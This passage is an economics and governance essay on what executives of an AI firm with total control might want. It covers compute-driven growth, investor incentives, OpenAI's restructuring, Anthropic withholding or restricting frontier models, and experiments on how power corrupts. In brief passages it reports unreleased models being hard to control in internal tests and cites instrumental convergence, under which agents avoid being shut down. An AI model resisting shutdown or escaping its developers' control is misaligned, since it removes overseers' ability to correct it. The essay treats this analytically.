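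If compute also does the scientific research, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2, for example, output grows by 30% a year when compute grows by 20%. Executives who wanted more of everything would therefore want more compute, and would want money only if they had to buy compute from someone else.

This could take a long time. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and cites a possible long-run capacity of 10<sup>54</sup>. He uses estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for one human brain, so by this crude measure the world's computers matched at most a hundred thousand brains. Until Firm A had built far more compute, it would have a reason to pay human workers because they would save it a scarce resource.

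Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which many owners sell compute for the value it adds to output. That assumption fails under total control, but the physical part of the model still applies, and it mostly supports the argument that profit would no longer be useful. Firm A could itself do all the work that growth depends on. Only accessory work would still require people, and the firm could do without it, though the ten might enjoy it.

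The basic model omits land, but Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University, stressed it when he replied to Musk. According to *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026), he thinks robots might build millions of homes but cannot create unlimited land in central Stockholm, London or New York. Energy, minerals and people's attention are limited too, and not everyone who wants a Van Gogh can have one. Andersson concludes that someone will always have to decide who gets things when there are not enough for everyone.

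Under total control, the ten would decide who gets scarce things. They could allocate them by order instead of through a market, so scarcity alone does not make money useful to Firm A. Money is useful to it only if the scarce thing belongs to someone it cannot or will not command.

If Firm A had to buy land, automation might make it more expensive or cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one good that automation makes cheap and another in fixed supply. Suppose people spend $60 of every $100 on manufactured goods and $40 on land, and then the price of the goods halves. If people buy only a third more goods, they spend $40 on them and have $60 left for land, so its price rises. If they buy three times as many, they spend $90 and have only $10 left for land, so its price falls. The price of land depends on total spending on the automated goods, so cheap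 goods do not necessarily lead to high rents.

Some things are valuable because a person made or did them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that status, human connection and handmade goods will become more expensive relative to everything AI can do. Its example is live theatre, which people pay extra for because it cannot scale. Firm A's robots could copy a potter's bowl perfectly, but the copy would not be handmade. The ten also could not make an actor want to perform by ordering her to.

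However, ten people can watch only a limited number of plays. If each spent $1 billion a year on such things, the total would be $10 billion, or 2.5% of Firm A's profit. Such goods would give the ten a reason to keep some income, but little reason to raise it from $400 billion to $500 billion.

### When someone else can outbid the firm

Wanting ever more profit makes most sense if somebody else is also very rich. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will last unless a single AI system plans the whole economy, because traders use prices to tell one another what things are worth. Firm A might run its own factories without prices, but it would still need prices to trade with a country it did not control.

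Suppose Firm A and a foreign state both want the same uranium deposits. If only Firm A doubles its wealth, it can outbid the state, but if both do, neither can buy a larger share. Each side therefore has a reason to keep getting richer, however rich it already is. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, the share of a fixed resource that someone can use lies between their share of purchasing power and their share of ownership. If Firm A had 60% of the purchasing power and owned 20% of the deposits, it could use between 20% and 60% of them.

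Small differences in saving can lead to large differences in wealth over a long period. If two equal fortunes grow at 5% and 4% a year, the first will be 2.6 times as large as the second after a century. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality, until the descendants of the most patient AI investors control whole galaxies. An owner who cares about such distant prospects always has a reason to want more wealth.

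A firm that someone can outbid does not have total control in the full sense. But the ten might not know whether their control was complete or how long it would last, so they might save money in case a rival appeared. They might also compete with each other. If all ten wanted the same island, they could vote on who gets it or hold an auction. If they used auctions, each would want to be richer than the other nine, even if nobody outside the firm could challenge them.

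### Share prices and futures without money

Investors have to price a firm's shares long before it has total control. James Miller, an economist, argues in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that they will ignore some of the worst possible outcomes. If an AI company exterminates humanity or brings about a world without money, its shareholders lose everything, but they would have lost everything with any other investment too. The share price therefore reflects what the company can expect to earn if money keeps its value. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller compares this to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth. A person should be willing to stake everything they own on that bet, because they would lose it all anyway if the asteroid hit.

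A hypothetical company is choosing between two projects. The safe one has a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and otherwise fails harmlessly. The risky one has a 60% chance of earning the same amount, a 20% chance of failing harmlessly and a 20% chance of ruining everyone. Ignoring interest and their dislike of risk, investors would value the safe project at $50 billion. Money keeps its value in 80% of the risky project's possible outcomes, and the project succeeds in three-quarters of those (60 out of 80), so investors would value it at $75 billion.

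Averaged over all possible futures, the risky project earns only $10 billion more. Accepting a 20% chance of ruin for that gain would make sense only if everyone's ruin were valued at less than $50 billion, which the world produces in under four hours. The risk would raise the share price even if it didn't improve the chance of success. With a 50% chance of success and a 20% chance of ruin, the risky project would be worth $62.5 billion to investors, compared with $50 billion for the safe one. Miller suggests that a company unable to raise money for a safe plan could attract investors by switching to one whose failure would be a catastrophe.

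Muehlhauser objected that investors could refuse to pay for such a project. Miller replied that a small investor's refusal changes almost nothing, because someone else will supply the money or another company will build the same thing. He argued that the investor faces the danger either way and may as well share in the gains.

In a comment printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with the reasoning but called the assumptions "quite extreme". Miller imagines one public company developing the whole system at once, so fast that nobody else can react. Hanson expected many competing companies to each add a small part. Miller admitted that past technologies support Hanson's view, but still saw a significant chance that an AI would improve itself to far beyond human level within days. The close race between leading developers in late 2026 looks more like what Hanson expected,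 although a firm with total control would be much closer to Miller's case.

Hanson also pointed out that 83.2% of private firms in the United States are managed by a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider futures in which money is worthless. Firm A's executives probably would too, because unlike a small investor, they decide whether the firm takes the risk, and they would be among those harmed if it went wrong. Miller's incentive is strongest for a company that has to please outside investors, and it would have little effect on the ten executives once they could ignore the share price.

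Investors should ignore only those futures in which every investment becomes worthless. If Firm A gained total control and stopped paying its shareholders while land and other companies' shares kept their value, its shareholders would have been better off investing elsewhere. Fear of this ordinary loss should lower the price of Firm A's shares today.

The danger of extinction can also lower the price. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. In the model, a higher chance of extinction narrows the gap between the prices of AI shares and other shares. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen notes minor errors in its handling of extinction. The result differs from Miller's because extinction replaces futures in which AI shares would have paid well, whereas ruin in Miller's example replaces harmless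 failures. If the 20% chance of ruin instead came out of the safe project's chance of success, reducing it to 30%, investors would value the project at $37.5 billion.

### OpenAI's notice to investors

OpenAI once told investors, in a notice on its website, that they might see no return and that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*. At the time, SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In September 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm still advised investors in its operating agreement to think of their money as given "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

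Investors put money in anyway. They may have dismissed the notice as lawyers' caution, or they may have cared only about futures in which they could spend their gains, as Miller expected.

OpenAI changed its structure on 28 October 2025, and its account of how the company works no longer includes the notice. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI received 26%, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

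Altman had explained the plan to employees that May, in a letter published by OpenAI (2025). He wrote that the old structure, which capped investors' profits, had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Altman had once said, as thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it. So the cap was meant for a company that dominated AGI, and OpenAI dropped it once that looked less likely.

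The letter gives another reason for the change, which is that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions. In June 2026 the company announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a public share offering. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who saw few other places for it to find that much capital. Whatever OpenAI's executives now believe about money after AGI, they need investors who expect to be able to spend their returns.

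### Why competing firms might earn little

If there are many AGI companies, investors have a different reason to worry, which is that money might keep its value while the companies earn very little. Once AI systems can improve themselves, each company's system should find much the same improvements. The companies buy similar chips and train on similar data, so in time their products would become nearly identical and customers would choose the cheapest.

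Suppose a job uses $1 of compute and is worth $10 to the customer. Two companies with interchangeable systems will undercut each other until the price is barely above $1, and the customer keeps almost all of the remaining $9. Companies that sell water or electricity can face the same problem, however much people need what they sell. An AI company might still earn something from a well-known brand, exclusive data, or a few months' lead. But most of the profit would go to the owners of things that stay scarce, such as chips, land and power. This fits Restrepo's model, in which income flows to the owners of compute.

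A firm with total control would have no rival selling a similar product, so it could charge nearly $10 for the same job. The prospect of thin margins also gives competing companies a strong reason to want that position, since a sole seller would earn almost $9 on a job that earns each of them next to nothing. Once a firm had total control, though, the $9 would be worth only what it could buy from people the firm could not command.

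## Selling the best model or keeping it inside the firm

Outsiders cannot see what Firm A's ten executives want, but they can look for evidence in what the firm sells. When an AI company finishes a new model, it can sell access to it or keep it for its own research, engineering and planning. Internal deployment means using a model inside the firm that built it, whether or not the firm also sells it. A firm that wants profit will usually sell its best model, because customers will pay most for that one. If Firm A stopped selling its best model and never made up the lost income, that would probably be the earliest public sign that its executives wanted something else more than profit. The sign could be misleading, because even a firm that cares only about profit sometimes gains by holding a product back. Outsiders might also not know that a better model existed.

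### What selling brings in and what it costs

A sole seller can charge customers most of what its model is worth to them. A better model can do more jobs, and customers will pay more for some of the jobs the previous model could already do. Selling can also make governments dependent on the firm, so executives who wanted power and didn't care about money might still sell to them.

Selling access to a model uses computing power that the firm could otherwise use for research. When Anthropic put its Claude Fable 5 model on general sale on 9 June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge by use. Anthropic hoped to return the model to subscriptions once it had enough capacity, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

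Selling the model also helps rivals catch up. They can ask it many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. An Anthropic help page lists distillation attempts among the things Fable 5's safeguards block. Such safeguards may slow rivals down, but customers still have to be able to read the answers they pay for.

Firm A also gives up exclusive use of the model if it sells access. While nobody else has the model, Firm A can find flaws in other organisations' software, spot promising investments first, and plan with better advice than any rival or government. Once it sells access, buyers can do the same things and use the model to defend themselves against Firm A.

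### When withholding pays

Suppose Firm A would earn $400 billion a year by selling its best model and $250 billion by selling only an older one. Withholding the best model then costs it $150 billion a year. Let *S* be this forgone sales profit, *E* the yearly value of exclusive use (including whatever the freed chips produce), and *L* the yearly value of a longer lead. The firm gains by withholding when

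*E* + *L* > *S*

For Firm A's owners as a group, exclusive use and the longer lead would have to be worth more than $150 billion a year. The ten executives bear only 2% of the cost:

| Yearly profit going to | If Firm A sells its best model | If it sells only the older one | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | $400 billion | $250 billion | $150 billion |
| The ten executives together | $8 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |
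| Each executive | $800 million | $500 million | $300 million |

If sole use of the model is worth more than $3 billion a year to the ten, whether for influence, safety or a project they love, they will withhold it even if the other owners get nothing in return.

Some of the benefit of withholding the model might reach all the owners. Suppose Firm A's own researchers use the model to make discoveries that add $100 billion a year to profit. Withholding then costs the owners a net $50 billion, of which the ten bear $1 billion. They will withhold if their private gain is worth more than $1 billion.

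A firm that cares only about profit may also have reason to withhold its best model. Suppose Firm A keeps the model to itself for one year before selling it, which delays serious rivals by six months. Firm A gives up $150 billion during that year. If rivals would cut its yearly profit from $400 billion to $40 billion, the six-month delay is worth $180 billion. Every owner ends up better off, although an observer during that year would have seen the firm turn down $150 billion.

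The result also depends on how much control the firm has. If rivals sold models nearly as good as Firm A's best, customers would abandon an outdated one, and Firm A could lose most of its sales by withholding. A monopolist would lose only the $150 billion, because its customers couldn't buy a better model elsewhere. Under total control, the ten could take all the profit for themselves, so withholding would cost them the full $150 billion instead of $3 billion, but they might have little use for the money. A longer lead would also be worth little, because they would have no rivals. They would withhold mainly to stop new rivals from appearing, and sell mainly to get things from people they could not or would not command.

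### Would monopoly prices make a single project sell?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson asked what would happen if Western AGI projects merged into one, or if all but the leader closed. They expected the remaining project to work closely with the US government, so it would not be a private monopoly like Firm A, but it would also have to choose whether to sell its best model. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project would not need to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors, so Hadshar and Davidson expected everyone else to have worse access to AI.

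A commenter below the post doubted this. Competing companies charge customers little more than it costs to run the models, and sometimes less. A single project with a big lead could charge far more, and might have to if AGI turned out to be very expensive and the government did not want to pay for it. The commenter also thought that a single employer could pay AI researchers less. On this view, a monopoly has more reason to sell than a competitor does.

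The reply was that a project with a big lead could charge monopoly prices for its weaker models and keep the best ones to strengthen its position. The commenter mostly accepted this, but pointed out that the project could still make money by selling its best model, so it would have to want to keep the model more than it wanted that money.

For Firm A, the temptation is $150 billion, the difference between $400 billion and $250 billion. High monopoly prices give a sole seller a reason to sell something, but they give it a reason to sell its best model only if customers would pay much more for that model than for an older one. A shop that uses AI for bookkeeping may be happy with the older model, while a drug company searching for a new molecule might pay a great deal for the better one. A bigger jump in ability would probably increase both the sales lost by withholding the model and the value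 of exclusive use, but neither side of the exchange estimated which would grow faster.

The commenter also wondered whether several equally advanced projects might all decline to sell. Suppose setting up a sales operation costs $10 million and a project that sells alone earns $100 million. If several sell, competition wipes out their earnings and each loses its $10 million. Each would like to be the only seller, but all might prefer no sales to a price war. The reply was that any of them could start selling at any time, and that they would all need revenue eventually. The commenter then conceded that the idea was unlikely. Setting up might be cheap, and the first seller keeps an advantage because customers are slow to switch, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. The leading companies' behaviour so far also counts against the idea, since they have competed hard for customers.

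Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to make a single project share its AI, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Cotra proposes a legal duty to sell any model that a company uses internally. Hadshar and Davidson caution that a single project could abandon such arrangements more easily than a company can ignore its competitors, because the project's survival would not depend on keeping them.

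### Telling profit, safety and power apart

A firm might withhold a model because it expects to earn more later, because it thinks the model is dangerous, or because it wants an advantage over everyone else. It could give the same public explanation in each case, and its executives might have all three motives at once. Some evidence can still help distinguish these motives.

The best evidence of why a firm keeps its best model to itself is probably how it uses the model. Executives who want power would give their own staff full use of it, above all for building the next model. Executives who fear that the model could escape their control have reason to limit internal use too. But executives who fear only that criminals will misuse it can let their staff use it freely, so full internal use does not prove that a safety concern is insincere.

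Who gets access and when the restriction ends can also help show why a firm is restricting a model. A cautious firm would favour people who can repair the damage the model might do, and would release it more widely once its safeguards passed a test the firm had announced beforehand. A firm short of chips would release it when more chips arrived, probably to whoever paid most. If the firm released each model only after building a much better one for itself, that would suggest it wanted to stay ahead of its customers. This pattern would also fit a firm that needed a long time for testing, so outsiders would have to examine the tests to tell which explanation was right.

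A large loss that the firm never recovers is evidence against a profit motive, but the firm could be seeking either safety or power. Letting independent inspectors see the unreleased models and how staff use them is better evidence of a safety motive, since people planning to misuse an advantage would want to hide it.

### Anthropic's restricted models, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The partners included Amazon Web Services, which runs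 much of the world's computing infrastructure and could repair its own software. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published such a description for a model it was not selling, and that it announced no plans for a commercial release. A firm seeking a secret advantage would be unlikely to have published so much, though the description was also good advertising.

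Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the wider release came less than three months later. Fable 5 was a model of the same class, with added safeguards that passed risky requests about hacking or biology to an older model. Approved partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, over 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the older model, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. For most purposes, then, the public could buy the best model Anthropic had announced.

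Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). (Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill.) Partners paid no more for Mythos 5 than the public paid for Fable 5, so Anthropic does not seem to have restricted Mythos 5 in order to charge a premium. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the restriction in the next version, selling Fable 5.1 to everyone in September but keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

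One of Fable 5's limits is harder to interpret. Anthropic made the model less helpful to people building advanced language models, for example when they asked about the systems used for training, and did not plan to tell them when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and began telling users when it passed their requests to an older model, but it kept the limit, which Willison thought it should have dropped.

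All three motives fit this decision, which might slow a dangerous feedback loop, protects Anthropic's sales from competitors, and keeps a powerful research tool in Anthropic's hands. The limit applied to customers but not to Anthropic's own researchers. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). A company that agreed would give up the exclusive use that matters most to anyone seeking power. But Howard's claim that the frontier would then stop advancing seems too strong, because a rival could use the model to overtake the leader.

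The US government can also take a model off the market. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody and restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A firm with total control would not have to withhold its best models from customers against its wishes, as Anthropic did for almost three weeks.

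### Stronger models that nobody can buy

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November. The sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, and as difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release such models. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

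Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits over safety by releasing models too soon. Hadshar and Davidson worried about the opposite, that a project without competitors would not release its best models. Both fears are reasonable because they concern different situations. Anthropic and OpenAI have close rivals and need revenue, so they are under pressure to sell. Without rivals, that pressure would weaken, and a firm could more easily give in to the temptation to keep its best models to itself.

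Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell scientific or business products built on them. This would make withholding cheaper. If Firm A could earn $100 billion a year from such products on top of the $250 billion it earns from the older model, withholding would cost its owners $50 billion and the ten executives $1 billion.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Internal-only use would not solve the safety problem, because a model that its developers cannot control is also dangerous inside the company, where it may have access to valuable systems and help to build its successor.

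Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). And it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Models already on sale were unaffected (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

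Anthropic's limit on internal use is the best evidence in the 2026 record that safety was a real motive, because a company that wanted only an advantage over others would have let its staff use the model fully. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, but outsiders may become better able to check such accounts. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

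Anthropic also promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add only 84 days in total. The promise therefore only briefly restricts the firm's exclusive use of a new model for AI research, where that use is most valuable.

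Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a more mixed record, in which Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

The November delays may not have cost shareholders anything. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, including rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. If investors reward caution, a company that depends on them can delay a dangerous model and still be seeking profit. Firm A's executives would not need investors' approval, so they would delay such a model only if the danger mattered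 to them personally.

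## The motives that could replace profit

Firm A's ten executives would no longer answer to anyone, so they could use its AI for whatever they personally cared about. If they no longer deliberately chose profit, five motives could explain what the firm did next. Most people would have more than one of these motives.

Some people want power for its own sake. If the ten were like that, they would spend Firm A's resources on whatever made them harder to remove, such as surveillance, weapons and gifts to people whose support they needed. They would turn down profitable sales that strengthened anyone else.

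Others have a mission to benefit people outside the firm. Executives with a mission would spend money on people who could never pay them back. But "benefit humanity" is a vague instruction. One executive might want to cure malaria first and another to prevent a war. If the firm had total control, no customer, voter or judge could settle the disagreement, so the firm's actions would depend on whose interpretation of the mission won.

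An executive may also want admiration, now or after death. Someone with this motive would favour large, visible gifts over useful but dull ones. The motive would also give the ten a reason to leave other people some freedom, because praise means little from people who dare not criticise. That reason is weaker for someone who mainly wants to be admired after death, since a firm with total control could write the history books.

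Personal projects are things the ten want done whether or not anyone approves, such as the space programme or a cure for their own ageing. The danger is that they would neglect other people, even though they need not want power over them or wish them harm. If the rockets needed a city's electricity, the ten might take it without much thought.

Profit-seeking could also continue out of habit, even if nobody wanted the profit. When Firm A gained total control, it would already have long contracts, five-year plans and millions of AI systems that its engineers had trained to raise sales. Those systems would go on setting prices and chasing late payments until someone gave them different orders. The clearest sign of this would be a growing pile of unspent money. The ten could change the systems' orders in an afternoon, so the habit would last only as long as they didn't strongly want anything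 else.

Three events would help outsiders tell these motives apart:

| What the ten mainly want | A newcomer builds an equally good AI | Firm A's AI discovers a cheap cure for malaria | An elected government asks to take over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep control | They stop the newcomer | They trade the cure for loyalty | They refuse |
| To carry out a mission | They stop the newcomer only if they think its AI is dangerous | They give the cure away | They agree if they trust the government with the mission |
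| Status and a legacy | They try to outshine the newcomer | They give the cure away under their own names | They may agree, if people would admire them for it |
| A personal project | They do nothing unless the project is at risk | They may not bother to produce it | They agree if the project can continue |
| Nothing in particular (profit by habit) | Their AI systems cut prices or make an offer for the company | Their AI systems sell it | They ask what the contracts require |

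Outsiders might wait a long time for such a test. Until then, most of these motives could lead to much the same behaviour, because the ten would first want to make sure that nobody could stop them.

### Why control tends to come first

Suppose the ten want to rid the world of malaria and expect the work to take twenty years. A government or a rival that could overrule them might end the work early, so they have a reason to make sure no one can overrule them, even if they dislike being in charge. The same is true if they want to build a colony on Mars or leave a legacy that a successor could spoil. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that people who would be content with moderate power still seek more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom later applied the idea to AI systems.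 Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence to mean that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same early steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being shut down.

The argument gives the ten a reason to keep control, but other reasons can outweigh it. Let *p* be the chance, in their own estimation, that they achieve their aim if they keep control, and *q* the chance if they hand it over. Let *V* be the value they put on the aim, and *K* what holding on costs them in effort, danger and bad conscience. They keep control if

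(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *K*

If the people in control put the chance of ending malaria at 90% under their own control and 60% under an elected government, and would pay $100 billion to see it ended, control is worth $30 billion to them. Under total control, *K* would probably be small, since AI systems would do the tiring work and no army would threaten them. But *p* is their own estimate, and people who had just beaten every rival would probably set it too high.

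They would give up control if they trusted a successor at least as much as themselves, or if keeping it would defeat their aim. George Washington is an example of the second case. He returned his military commission to Congress in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. He wanted a republic, and a president who ruled for life would have damaged it. Stepping down also brought him more admiration than another term could have.

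Other rulers gave up power, and their work was later undone. The Roman dictator Sulla killed his enemies, rewrote the constitution and resigned in about 79 BC. Within ten years, Roman politicians had reversed important parts of his reforms. The emperor Diocletian retired in 305 after arranging the succession, and his successors were soon fighting one another. Both men accepted the risk of the kind of loss described in the argument.

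People do sometimes give up great power, but such cases are famous partly because they are rare. Washington also had a Congress to hand his power to. If Firm A had gained total control by making governments depend on it, the ten might find no institution that could take over. They might also fear prosecution for how they had gained control, which would give them a reason to keep it that is unrelated to malaria.

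A founder can give up money without giving up control. In 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, who founded the clothing company Patagonia, gave 98% of the company's shares, all nonvoting, to an environmental nonprofit. The family put the voting shares in a trust that it helps oversee. A founder who pledges a fortune to charity but keeps the votes likewise shows only that money is not the main thing he wants.

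### The 2017 emails and the trial of Musk's suit

In 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit, its founders argued about control. They were planning a for-profit company to raise more money, and one of them, Elon Musk, wanted to run it. Musk wrote that he would clearly control the company at first but that this would change quickly. In September, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk and Sam Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

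Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that he did not want to control the finished AGI. They answered that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, and they feared that he would keep it as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. All three worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever thought this was a reason not to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

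They had doubts about Altman as well. *Musk v. Altman* (2026), an account of the later trial, quotes their remark that "we don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you". They also questioned whether AGI was his primary motivation. So even colleagues who had worked with both men for almost two years could not tell what either man wanted. Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating and would have had less say if Musk had more, so the emails are not neutral evidence. But they complained about control and said little about greed.

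Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. According to PBS, he claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission, to develop AI for the good of humanity, when it added a for-profit arm. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not have unilateral control. In effect, Musk accused OpenAI of seeking money, and OpenAI accused him of seeking power.

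The trial did not decide between them. The court had to decide whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves (Fortune, 2026). After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he should have known of the change by 2019, when the company created its first profit-making subsidiary. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Their role was advisory, but on 18 May 2026 the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

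### Founders who had to choose

What founders do when money and control conflict is better evidence of what they want than their emails, which they write to persuade one another. In *The founder's dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) calls this a choice between being "rich" and being "king". A new company needs outside money and skilled people, and investors and recruits usually want some control in return. A founder who shares power tends to build a more valuable company, but often loses the job of running it.

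Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured the trade-off in 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups, using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. About half the companies answered the survey more than once, so he could compare the same company at different times as well as different companies.

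Each point of control that founders had given up was associated with a valuation 17.1% higher in the first comparison and 22.0% higher in the second. (Wasserman describes these as the percentages of value a company loses with each extra point of control its founders keep, but his coefficients imply losses of about 15% and 18%.) The difference in money raised was larger. The trade-off was just as strong in industries that need little capital. In companies two years old or younger, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, perhaps because a founder is often the best person to lead a company while it develops its first product.

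These figures do not prove that founders gave up money to stay in charge. Some may have tried to attract investors and failed, which would leave them with full control of a low-value company. Wasserman also measured the value of the company, and a founder's wealth depends on how much of it he owns. If he owns 60% of a company worth $10 million, he has $6 million. If sharing control raises its value to $12 million but cuts his stake to 40%, he has $4.8 million, so he would be richer if he kept control.

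In one of Wasserman's clearer cases, Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology and gave outside investors three of the five board seats. The board replaced him with a professional manager, who led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admits that he could never have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he funded everything himself for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed in the top job, even if that meant slower growth. Wasserman also cites surveys in which MIT graduates who had founded technology companies said that independence and challenge mattered more to them than financial gain.

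If the same pattern holds for much larger companies, the need for outside money should keep many founders who prize control away from the frontier of AI, where a company has to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. Founders who raise such sums and still keep most of the votes are exceptions, perhaps because investors want the shares badly enough to accept the terms. Firm A's executives would no longer have to choose between wealth and control, so outsiders would lose one of the few ways to learn which mattered more to them.

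### What power does to the people who get it

The ten might also change once they had power. Comparing powerful people with others cannot show whether power changes people, because selfish people may be more likely to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, therefore randomly assigned people real power over other people's money.

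In their first experiment, 478 students at a Swiss business school took part, and 162 of them became leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, which the researchers then exchanged for cash. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's total by 20, or gain 50 points at a cost to the follower of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. Some had three followers instead of one. The more power leaders had, the more likely they were to choose an option that enriched them and left the group poorer:

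| Estimated chance of a self-serving choice | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the self-serving option, and everyone heard the result. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each. After the first five, 72 leaders got two more followers, and after ten they also got the 150-point option. Among leaders who had originally rejected the self-serving option, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those with high power.

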